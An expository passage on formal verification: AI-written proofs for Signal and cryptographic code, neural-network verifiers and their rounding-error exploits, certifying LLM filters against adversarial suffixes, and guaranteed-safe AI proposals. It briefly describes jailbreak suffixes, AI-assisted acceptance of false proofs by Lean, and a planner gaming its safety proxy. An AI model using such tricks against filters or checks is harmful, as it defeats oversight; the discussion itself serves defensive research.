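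The Beneficial AI Foundation, Signal, and Lean FRO, which develops Lean, launched a public project called Signal Shot in April 2026. According to Infobae, it is meant to cover the complete app as well as the protocol, which is a broader goal than the DeepMind team's. It starts from the Rust source code and translates it into Lean with a tool called Aeneas, so its proofs will depend on Aeneas and the Rust compiler, whereas DeepMind's depend on the description of the Arm chip.

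Signal Shot is further from completion. Beneficial AI Foundation's *PQXDH in Lean* states a theorem that the handshake is secure against an attacker who controls the network, but marks it as incomplete. One part of the theorem covers an attacker who records messages today and waits for a quantum computer to decrypt them. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that earlier verification of smaller parts of Signal's code gave them a head start.

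A proof about a translation can miss a fault in the translator, as Kobeissi's examples for hax showed. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) guards against this in Aeneas by running each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same test inputs and rejecting the pair if any outputs differ. These tests don't prove the translation correct, but they can catch a mistranslation that no proof about the Lean version would reveal.

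Microsoft also uses Aeneas. The company is rewriting parts of SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, in Rust and proving in Lean that the new code computes what the cryptographic standards require. Such a proof doesn't cover timing, because a compiler can turn source code that takes the same time for every secret into machine code whose timing depends on the secret. Microsoft has a separate testing tool, Revizor, to look for leaks of that kind.

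The earliest of these proofs for Signal's new ratchet are much weaker than DeepMind's but better suited to software that keeps changing. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs from 2025 that cover only the core of the code and catch faults such as crashes. They run again automatically whenever Signal's engineers edit that code. DeepMind's theorem covers one binary, and the next release of libsignal will be a different binary. How useful the theorem remains depends on how easily agents can repair 6.5 million lines of proof after each update.

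*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library of key-exchange arithmetic that Signal uses. The proof is about the Rust source, uses Verus instead of Lean, and leaves out the versions written for processors' vector instructions. It could fill one of the gaps in the Signal proofs only if somebody showed that both use the same contract and that the compiler preserved what CryptoProver proved.

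### What a proof costs now

The proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years, not "twenty years" as Tom's Hardware reports. CryptoProver needed 11.4 hours and $466.99 in AI model fees. That price excludes writing the contracts and the library of trusted facts, which CryptoProver takes as given.

Most other figures also come from the developers themselves. A June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers describes a proof about Move, a programming language for digital assets, that took 27 working days with AI help, against an estimate of five to six months without it. If the estimate is right, the proof took roughly a quarter of the time. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that parallel coding agents ported the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks. Tom's Hardware reports that the original took six years, but a port starts with a finished specification and proof to imitate. Google did the Signal work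 as research and refused to disclose the cost.

Verina, a benchmark of 189 small programming tasks in Lean, appeared in 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini proved programs correct in 3.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. By October 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* had introduced a harder benchmark, AEGIS, to provide tasks that the paper's own prover did not already solve. This suggests rapid progress, though the evidence is the developers' account of their own system.

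*ProofCoder* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, between two systems using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 200 lemmas from a software verification competition. The earlier system, AutoRocq, proved 43% of them at an average cost of 68 cents, and one configuration of ProofCoder proved 55.5% at 52 cents. The gain came from how the system used the model. It was largest on loop invariants, traditionally one of the hardest parts of a proof, where the success rate rose from 28.1% to 47.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a year old by then, so newer models would probably do better.

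### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

In passages that Tom's Hardware quotes, Chaudhuri and colleagues report that most of their effort went into specifications and that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". They also found that writing specifications against real code stress-tested the research literature. Cryptographers have spent decades defining security for protocols like Signal's. Most software has no comparable body of definitions, so specifying it is likely to be harder.

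Having several models write the specification separately and looking for disagreements can miss errors that the models share. In *FCP* (2026), checks on eight programming tasks flagged all 72 planted bugs, including one that appeared only after six calls and that exhaustive testing within a limited range had missed. But on a task about gift cards, two separate formalisations of the English requirement contained the same misreading. The code satisfied both, and the proofs established only that it followed the misreading for every input. Knight and Leveson likewise found shared faults in separately written programs.

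However, there is evidence that people need not write or review every specification. CryptoProver writes the internal specifications, so people only have to supply a library's top-level contracts. There may be hundreds of internal specifications between those contracts and the library's smallest functions. Teams can also reuse definitions. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes agents that design protocols for keeping computers in agreement and prove them in Lean. Experts define the safety properties in advance, and once researchers have checked the shared definitions, they need to read only what is specific to each new protocol.

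Failed proofs and limited tools also still hold projects back. The ProofCoder configuration above failed on almost half of its lemmas. FCP's translator could not translate 19 of 322 cases because the code used features it doesn't support. Leonardo de Moura's slides for Signal Shot, *signal shot pre launch*, identify the barrier as "platform readiness", meaning the tools and libraries around the models. Infobae reports that Chaudhuri told Wired the method has a long way to go before it could scale to all the world's software.

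Specifications seem to be the main constraint for small, critical components such as cryptographic libraries, where agents can now supply the proofs. For large applications, proofs, tools and specifications are all still unsolved problems. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application, and better provers won't change that.

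"Specification writing" may also be the wrong name for the constraint, since models already draft specifications. Someone who understands what the software is needed for still has to read the draft and notice what it permits, and that takes time.

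## Proving properties of neural networks

Manufacturer B's proof can't stop a nurse from loading a drug at the wrong concentration. A camera on the pump could help, if a neural network read the concentration from the drug's label and the pump compared it with the nurse's setting. The program that runs such a network is short. In a common design, the numbers from the camera pass through a series of layers, and layer i computes

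vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢvᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where vᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers from the layer before, Wᵢ and bᵢ are fixed numbers called parameters, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. An engineer could prove that the program does this arithmetic correctly, much as she proved the dose check, and her proof would hold whatever the parameters are.

It would not show that the network reads labels correctly, because that depends on parameters chosen by an automatic training process. She would need a specification such as "if the photo shows a label that reads 15 mg/mL, the output is 15". The condition on the output is exact, but the condition on the photo isn't. The network receives only a list of brightness values, so she would need a rule stating which of all possible lists show such a label. Such a rule would make the network largely unnecessary, but nobody can write one.

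Researchers have mostly worked around this gap. Some verify networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, such as distances and speeds. Others prove a weaker property that can be stated without labels.

### Local robustness

The weaker property is that small changes to an input leave the answer as it was. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network N δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if

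N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ

where N(x) is the network's answer and ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and δ is 0.1, an attacker may lighten or darken every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range, in any pattern. A proof of this property is a robustness certificate.

Testing can't replace the proof. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and testing every combination of just their lowest and highest permitted values would take more than 10⁹²⁴ images.

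### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest way to get a certificate is to run the network on ranges, as Astrée does with ordinary programs. Take a network with two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

Suppose it answers "yes" when y is above 0. Since h₁ and h₂ are always equal, y is always 0.1 and the answer never changes. Interval arithmetic can confirm this for a narrow range of inputs but not for a wider one:

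| Quantity | Both inputs in [0.4, 0.6] | Both inputs in [0.48, 0.52] |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.96, 1.04] |
| h₁, and also h₂ | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.96, 1.04] |
| h₁ − h₂ | [−0.4, 0.4] | [−0.08, 0.08] |
| y | [−0.3, 0.5] | [0.02, 0.18] |
| Proof that y > 0 | Fails | Succeeds |

The lower bound of −0.3 comes from combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which can't happen in the real network. If each input can vary by r on either side of 0.5, the lower bound on y is 0.1 − 4r, so the proof works only when r is below 0.025. The method is sound, because any property it proves does hold, but it is incomplete, because it can fail to prove a property that holds.

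The engineer could divide each input's range into five, cutting the wider square into 25 smaller ones, each 0.04 across, and prove y > 0 on each. With 3,072 inputs, the same division would produce more than 10²¹⁴⁷ boxes.

### Linear bounds and branching

A better remedy is to carry formulas through the network instead of numbers. With both inputs in [0.4, 0.6], their sum is positive, so ReLU doesn't change it. The verifier records that h₁ = h₂ = x₁ + x₂, so the two cancel in h₁ − h₂, giving y = 0.1 exactly.

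This gets harder when a ReLU's input could have either sign. Let both inputs lie in [−0.2, 0.2], so that their sum z lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. No single straight line matches ReLU over that range, but two lines can enclose it:

0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.2

Using the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂ gives h₁ − h₂ ≥ −0.2, and therefore y ≥ −0.1. Intervals would give only y ≥ −0.3. The relaxation recovers some of the lost precision, but not enough for a proof. The bound depends on the slope of the lower line, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 or 1 would bring the bound here back to −0.3, so modern verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

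The verifier completes the proof by branching, which means treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases. In the first, h₁ and h₂ both equal z, and in the second both are 0, so y is 0.1 either way. One split is enough for both neurons here because they share an input. In general, n undecided neurons could require 2ⁿ cases, so a verifier tries to split only where its bounds are too loose.

### The collision-avoidance networks

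ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones, originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. Its developers tried replacing the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. It takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak and a strong turn in each direction.

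Katz and colleagues verified these networks with a solver called Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. While searching for a violation, Reluplex lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the mismatch. It splits the search into two cases only if it has repaired the same neuron five times. A network of 300 neurons could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of cases, but after Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the neurons' values often determined which case applied to each of the others. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test queries within 93 seconds, while Z3 and another general SMT solver, CVC4, solved none of them with a limit of four hours per query.

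The proofs of realistic properties took much longer. These are seven of the ten that Katz and colleagues tried:

| Situation and required advice | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time | 4.6 days for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
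| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the one network tested | not given |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": repeat it or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

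The last failure exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. On reflection, this behavior was acceptable and the property was too strict, even though its inputs were only five familiar physical quantities.

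These properties do not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Proving that would also require a model of how aircraft move, like the one in the ACAS X proof, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of proof.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" also reports checks of local robustness at five arbitrary points. A network is locally robust at a point if its decision stays the same when each input changes by at most δ. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

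### Why some proofs take so long

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether any input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Running the network on an input quickly shows whether that input violates the property, but no known method quickly finds a violation, or rules one out, for every network.

Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ each be 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". Then

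1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can therefore compute "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". It can also compute "not q", as 1 − q, and count how many of n such conditions are true. A few extra neurons exclude inputs that aren't close to 0 or 1. Asking whether the count can reach n is then the same as asking whether all n conditions can be true together, and that is a well-known NP-complete problem called 3-SAT.

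Like the other hardness results, this one describes the worst case. Developers can also make the problem easier, for instance by including interval bounds in training so that the finished network has tight bounds. This limits their choice of network, just as writing only programs that a verifier can handle limits a programmer.

### The yearly competition

Developers of neural network verifiers have competed in an annual contest since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which tested 13 tools on 3,618 problems about 553 networks. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time.

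The winner was α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025. It computes linear bounds on graphics processors, tunes the slopes of those bounds and adds branching. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this combination. In the 2025 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, and the organisers recorded no wrong answer from it. The competition still includes the ACAS Xu problems. In 2025 each tool had 116 seconds for each of them, whereas Reluplex had sometimes needed days.

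Networks in the 2026 round range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier, and some of the problems for it involve changes to a single pixel. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, since another network has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The results also don't show what share of ordinary images a network handles robustly, because the designers of several benchmarks removed problems that were too easy.

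The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, but these have only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify small images with about 60% accuracy. The property to prove is that the classification stays the same when each brightness value changes by at most one step out of 255. The designers kept these networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

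A new entrant called vibecheck took second place in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with an AI coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. The use of an AI agent matters more here than it would for a Lean proof, because a tool must supply a counterexample when it reports a violation but doesn't have to supply a proof when it reports that a property holds. The organisers can catch a false report that a property holds only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. One benchmark designed for this purpose contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks miss, and another encodes 3-SAT puzzles with known solutions. Kaulen and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

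### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. A network's output therefore depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order varies between chips and software libraries. The pump's first proof failed for a similar reason, when the pump's eight-bit counter wrapped round.

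Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned these tiny errors into an attack. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, and two small image classifiers. Their method had three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it as robust.
2. Find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a different answer.
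3. Add random changes of about two ten-millionths and keep those that push the score further in the wrong direction.

Researchers tested 64 images on each of five implementations of the same network arithmetic, 320 cases in all. In 82 cases, they found an image that changed the network's answer within the region where MIPVerify had ruled out any such change. The worst implementation, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in half of its 64 cases.

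An ordinary photo probably won't lie so close to the edge, so accidental failures of this kind should be rare. But a certificate is supposed to hold against an attacker, who can choose the photo. Jia and Rinard warn that the simple repair of verifying a slightly larger δ than necessary guarantees nothing. They support this with a second attack, on the verifier CROWN, which has looser bounds and did not certify any of the darkened images they tried. When they could also design the network, however, they got CROWN to certify one whose answer they could change on all five implementations. A hospital that buys its label reader from an outside supplier is exposed to this second attack.

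A verifier can remain sound by adding a margin for rounding at every step, although the certificate then applies only to the implementation it describes. Another sound approach is to use numbers in the network that are coarse enough to eliminate rounding errors. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding left Reluplex without a guarantee of soundness. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim to have solved the problem for ordinary processors.

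The competition has had the same trouble. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. When they accepted counterexamples that were off by up to a millionth, the number of wrong or unsupported results rose from 62 to 495, most of them from a single tool that doesn't claim to be sound. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026 a counterexample has counted against other tools only if it violates the property on a fixed reference system, with no tolerance. They admit that the reference system also rounds.

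### Certificates from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), takes a different approach that does not require analyzing the network's interior. It turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which makes many copies of its input x, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns f's most common output across the copies.

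Suppose f answers "15" on a share p of all possible noisy copies of a label photo, and p is more than half. Then g answers "15" for every changed photo within a distance of

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which mathematicians call ℓ₂.

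To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around x, and of the inputs on which f answers "15" as a region that contains a share p of the cloud. An attacker moves x by a distance d, and the cloud moves with it. The worst region for g is the one that loses most of the cloud. It consists of the points whose probability falls most, relative to what it was, when the cloud moves. That ratio depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of movement, so the worst region is everything behind a flat wall at right angles to it. For a share p of the cloud to lie behind the wall, the wall must stand σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, the share behind it is

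Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This probability stays above one half as long as d is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The actual region may have any shape, but it can't lose more probability than the worst-case region. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326, so R is about 1.16.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the engineer has to estimate it from samples, and the certificate is therefore statistical. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, if f gives the same answer on all n noisy copies, p is at least about 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1 − 6.9/n with 99.9%. At 99.9% confidence, she needs nearly 700 unanimous runs to support p ≥ 0.99 for one photo. Doubling the radius with the same noise would take about 4 million. More noise also gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the label harder to read. Because the guarantee is for g, the pump has to run the network many times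 for every photo.

Unlike the test record of a driverless car, these samples don't have to resemble future use, because the engineer chooses the noise and the theorem covers every change within the radius, including changes made by an attacker.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. They wrote that no other certified defence had proved feasible at ImageNet's scale. The radius is small, though, because a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photo changes each one by about a third of a brightness step. Gaussian noise also certifies only this kind of distance, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work on noise that certifies regions of other shapes.

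### What a certificate leaves out

A numerically small change to an image can change its meaning. Suppose the pump's camera takes grey photos with brightness from 0 to 1, and the decimal point on a label covers one pixel. Removing the point turns "1.5 mg/mL" into "15 mg/mL" but moves the photo by a distance of at most 1. A certificate with a radius of 1.16 would guarantee that the network reads both labels the same way, so the network would misread one of them by a factor of ten. Moving the camera slightly does not change the label's meaning, but it can change thousands of pixels so much that no such certificate would cover the new photo.

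Some researchers describe more meaningful changes. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises indoor objects when the camera moves, but the movements are only around 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so a proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can produce.

A certified answer may also be wrong. Local robustness requires the network's answers to agree with each other, not with the truth, so a network that reads every label as "15 mg/mL" is perfectly robust. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) rates an attack on a smoothed classifier as stronger if it produces an image with a larger certified radius, within which the classifier is sure to give the same wrong answer. Because certified answers can be wrong, researchers usually report certified accuracy,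 the share of test images for which the answer is both correct and certified. Cohen and colleagues' 49% is a certified accuracy. Measuring it requires images with known answers, which the pump doesn't have when it photographs a new label.

### Proofs about language models

Robustness is harder to define for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewording can preserve it. The VNN-COMP benchmark for language, safeNLP, takes one approach to this problem, using filters that recognise certain messages to a chatbot, such as questions about whether it is human or requests for medical advice. For each example message, its designers generated misspellings and rewordings, partly with a language model. They used another model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, treated each list as a point, and took the smallest box containing all the resulting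 points. A verifier then has to prove that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

The verified filter has only about 4,000 parameters. The proof does not cover the much larger model that produces the 30 numbers, and a rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Kaulen and colleagues report the designers' suggestion that such filters could screen messages before they reach a larger model, but a proof of this kind would not cover that model's output.

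Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, prove a guarantee about full prompts with a simple argument. Attackers can often get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of odd-looking words at the end. Their procedure removes the last token (a word or part of a word), then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on each shortened version and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags the original request, the procedure will also block that request with any ending of up to d tokens added, because one of the shortened versions is the original request. Even a filter that flags everything meets this guarantee, and the guarantee doesn't cover requests that the filter misses without an added ending or that the attacker rewords.

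Another line of research tries to prove properties of a transformer itself by first figuring out how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of a few numbers. One way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every input. That takes 16.8 million runs for four numbers from 0 to 63, but it would take 10⁵⁰ runs for a ten-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

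An explanation of the mechanism can shorten the proof. If the model works by giving most weight to the largest number and copying it to the output, the proof may only need to bound how much weight the other numbers can get and how far they can disturb the copy. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and that more accurate explanations gave better bounds. Their main obstacle was the part of the model's arithmetic that no explanation covered. Each unexplained term is small, but a short proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst direction. The interval arithmetic for h₁ and h₂ relied on the same worst-case assumption.

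In a follow-up, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to small networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. For 45% of the networks they trained, their explanation led to a proof of at least 95% accuracy, about three times faster than checking every input. The method proved little about the rest, and a threefold speedup is far less than verifying a chatbot would require. Both studies also used tasks with a finite list of inputs and a known right answer for each.

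### "Harmful" has no formal definition

Even with unlimited computing power, proving that a chatbot is safe would require a precise definition of what to prove. Suppose a hospital wants to prove that a model never gives a harmful answer. "You can give 10 mL over the next hour" may be correct for an adult on one drug and fatal for a child on another. No list of forbidden answers can separate the two cases, because the words are identical. A definition of harm would have to refer to the patient, the drug and what the reader does next, and the model's input does not fully determine any of these.

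The engineer could define "harmful" as whatever a second network, trained on people's judgements, classifies as harmful. This definition is exact, so in principle there is something to prove. But the theorem would be about the second network's classifications, including its mistakes, so a model could satisfy it and still give harmful answers that the second network misses. The safeNLP benchmark has a similar weakness, because its categories come from labelled examples.

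She could instead pick a narrow property that a short program can check, for instance that no answer contains a number above 10 followed by "mL". The hospital wouldn't need to verify the model for that, since a small verified filter could block every such answer, although the filter would let "eleven millilitres" through.

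## Proposals to prove AI systems safe in the world

A proof about a chatbot's words does not cover what happens when somebody acts on them. Some researchers also want to prove what effects an AI system's outputs will have on the world.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name. A system belongs to it if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

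- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what nobody is sure of
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly than Alpern and Schneider did, to cover the most important requirements of any kind. For instance, a specification may limit the probability of a harm instead of forbidding the harm entirely.

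The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier checks each output before anything acts on it, just as the dose check tests an untrusted program's output before it reaches the pump's motor.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Component | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
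|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges go by intuition | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
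| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proposal calls for a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A level 8 verifier uses a search that can report, when it stops, how much it has not covered. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous model of the people around it.

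The dose check comes close to the top level for world models, although that level looks odd. Its limit on the commanded volume holds whatever the patient, the nurse and the weather do, but such a theorem can't establish anything about the patient's health.

### Machines that run only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

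In their plan, AI systems first discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as ordinary programs that carry proofs. Neural networks would help with the discovery, but most of the powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, because the workings of such networks look too messy to verify. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would help them spot omissions.

The hardware would enforce all this. A chip would refuse to run any program without a proof that it meets the chip's specification, and a worldwide standard would require manufacturers to build chips this way. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would have similar locks. A terrorist who wanted to use AI to design, make and spread a virus would then have to get past the design software, the chips it runs on, the synthesis machine and the drones.

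Unlike a proof about an individual program, such chips would remove the temptation to skip verification. Tegmark and Omohundro also write that even the most powerful AGI can't fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, but this argument from impossibility is weaker than it sounds. Although such a proof is logically impossible, people repeatedly got Lean's kernel to accept incorrect theorems in 2026 with help from AI models. An attack that is impossible in the model of a chip may also be possible on the chip itself, as Spectre was.

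They also expect that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find a vulnerability. However, some safe programs have no such proof, so when a proof is missing, the defender does not know whether the program is vulnerable.

Both men later co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which drops the word "only". It says somebody might instead extract a readable program from a neural network and prove that program safe directly. It also recommends less demanding methods, such as testing, alongside proofs, because nobody knows how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive.

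### A delivery robot and a pedestrian

Suppose a company wants to prove that its delivery robot never injures a pedestrian. The robot drives along pavements, a neural network plans its movements, and a verifier checks each plan against a world model before the wheels turn. The model has to contain at least:

- the robot's weight, speed, brakes and reaction time, and how a heavy parcel or a wet pavement changes them
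- the largest error in its distance measurements, and what its sensors can't see, such as a child behind a parked van
- where people are and how they might move
- which kinds of contact injure which people, since a bump that an adult shrugs off can break an old man's hip

It's easy to leave something out. One of the examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a household robot that must let no harm come to humans. Its world model lists the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the limits of the robot, but not the humans. (The paper's example of a self-driving car does include them.)

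Nobody can predict what a pedestrian will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should specify a set of possible behaviours instead, and that the proof should cover every one of them. The engineer might assume only that pedestrians move no faster than u, in any direction. Let v be the robot's speed, τ the delay before its brakes act, a the rate at which they slow it down, d the measured distance to a pedestrian and e the largest measurement error. The robot can always stop before the pedestrian reaches it if

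d − e > vτ + v²/(2a) + u(τ + v/a)

The first two terms on the right add up to the distance the robot covers before it stops. The last is the farthest the pedestrian can move towards the robot in that time. The verifier approves a plan only if this condition stays true for every pedestrian. Otherwise, the robot brakes.

A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts after 0.2 seconds and brakes at 3 metres per second squared has to keep about 2.9 metres from everybody, assuming that pedestrians jog at up to 3 metres per second and that the measurement error is 10 cm. On ice that cuts the braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, it has to keep more than 12 metres away. The proof doesn't need a theory of human behaviour, but the robot will spend much of a busy afternoon stopped or moving very slowly. The proof also fails for a cyclist who rides at 6 metres per second and for a child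 hidden behind a van.

The engineer has proved that the robot never touches anyone while it's moving, but "injure" covers more than that. A pedestrian might trip over the stationary robot, or step into the road to avoid it and get hit by a car, and people will disagree about whether the robot injured him. "Pedestrian" also has unclear cases, such as a toddler on a scooter or a man asleep on the pavement. Formal definitions of harm and causation exist, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither concept is easy to formalise in general.

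"No contact while moving" is therefore a proxy, and they warn that a proxy which works in normal situations can fail once a system optimises against it. A planner that minimises delivery time might learn that people jump off the pavement when the robot drives straight at them. The specification allows this as long as the robot can still stop in time.

### What a probability bound is worth

All of this holds only if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the case where it might not be. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, whatever happened before, then a property that somebody has proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

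(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the robot's verifier works in steps of a tenth of a second, an eight-hour day has 288,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 75% probability of an injury-free day. Raising that to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in 288 million.

The company needs evidence for that figure. If it ran robots for 3,000 days and never found the model wrong at any step, the 3/n rule would support an error rate of at most one in 288 million steps, at 95% confidence. But 3,000 days without an injury would support the same 99.9% directly, without a proof.

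The proof is useful only when the model is easier to check than the injury rate, which is often the case. Engineers can test the brakes on ice thousands of times in a laboratory, and they can log every pedestrian who exceeds 3 metres per second, including the many who never come near a robot. They can then correct the model before anybody gets hurt. The bound is also pessimistic, since most errors in the model won't lead to a collision.

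ε is less reassuring in other ways, because one icy morning can make the model wrong for the whole fleet at once, and someone who wants to cause an accident can wait for such a morning. Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, so a value of ε estimated from last year's data may not apply.

### Where models of the world run out

The main objections to both proposals concern the model, and better provers would not resolve them. Nobody has anything like a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was close to the limit of what anybody could do. Proving by simulation that a new DNA sequence can't hurt anyone would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells.

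The starting data are missing too. In 2024, scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Even with a perfect knowledge of physics, people can't determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which they have to infer from observation.

The record of proving physical systems safe is also poor. Engineers verified software for the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Despite enormous investment, self-driving cars still don't come with a proof that they won't crash.

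Omohundro accepts most of these difficulties but argues that engineers can design machines to be verifiable, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, the engineering disciplines have formal models based on those laws, and some researchers are now writing such models in Lean. He expected AI to make proofs easy to produce within a few years. His priority is infrastructure that AI can't attack, a much more modest goal than proving that an artificial brain will always behave well.

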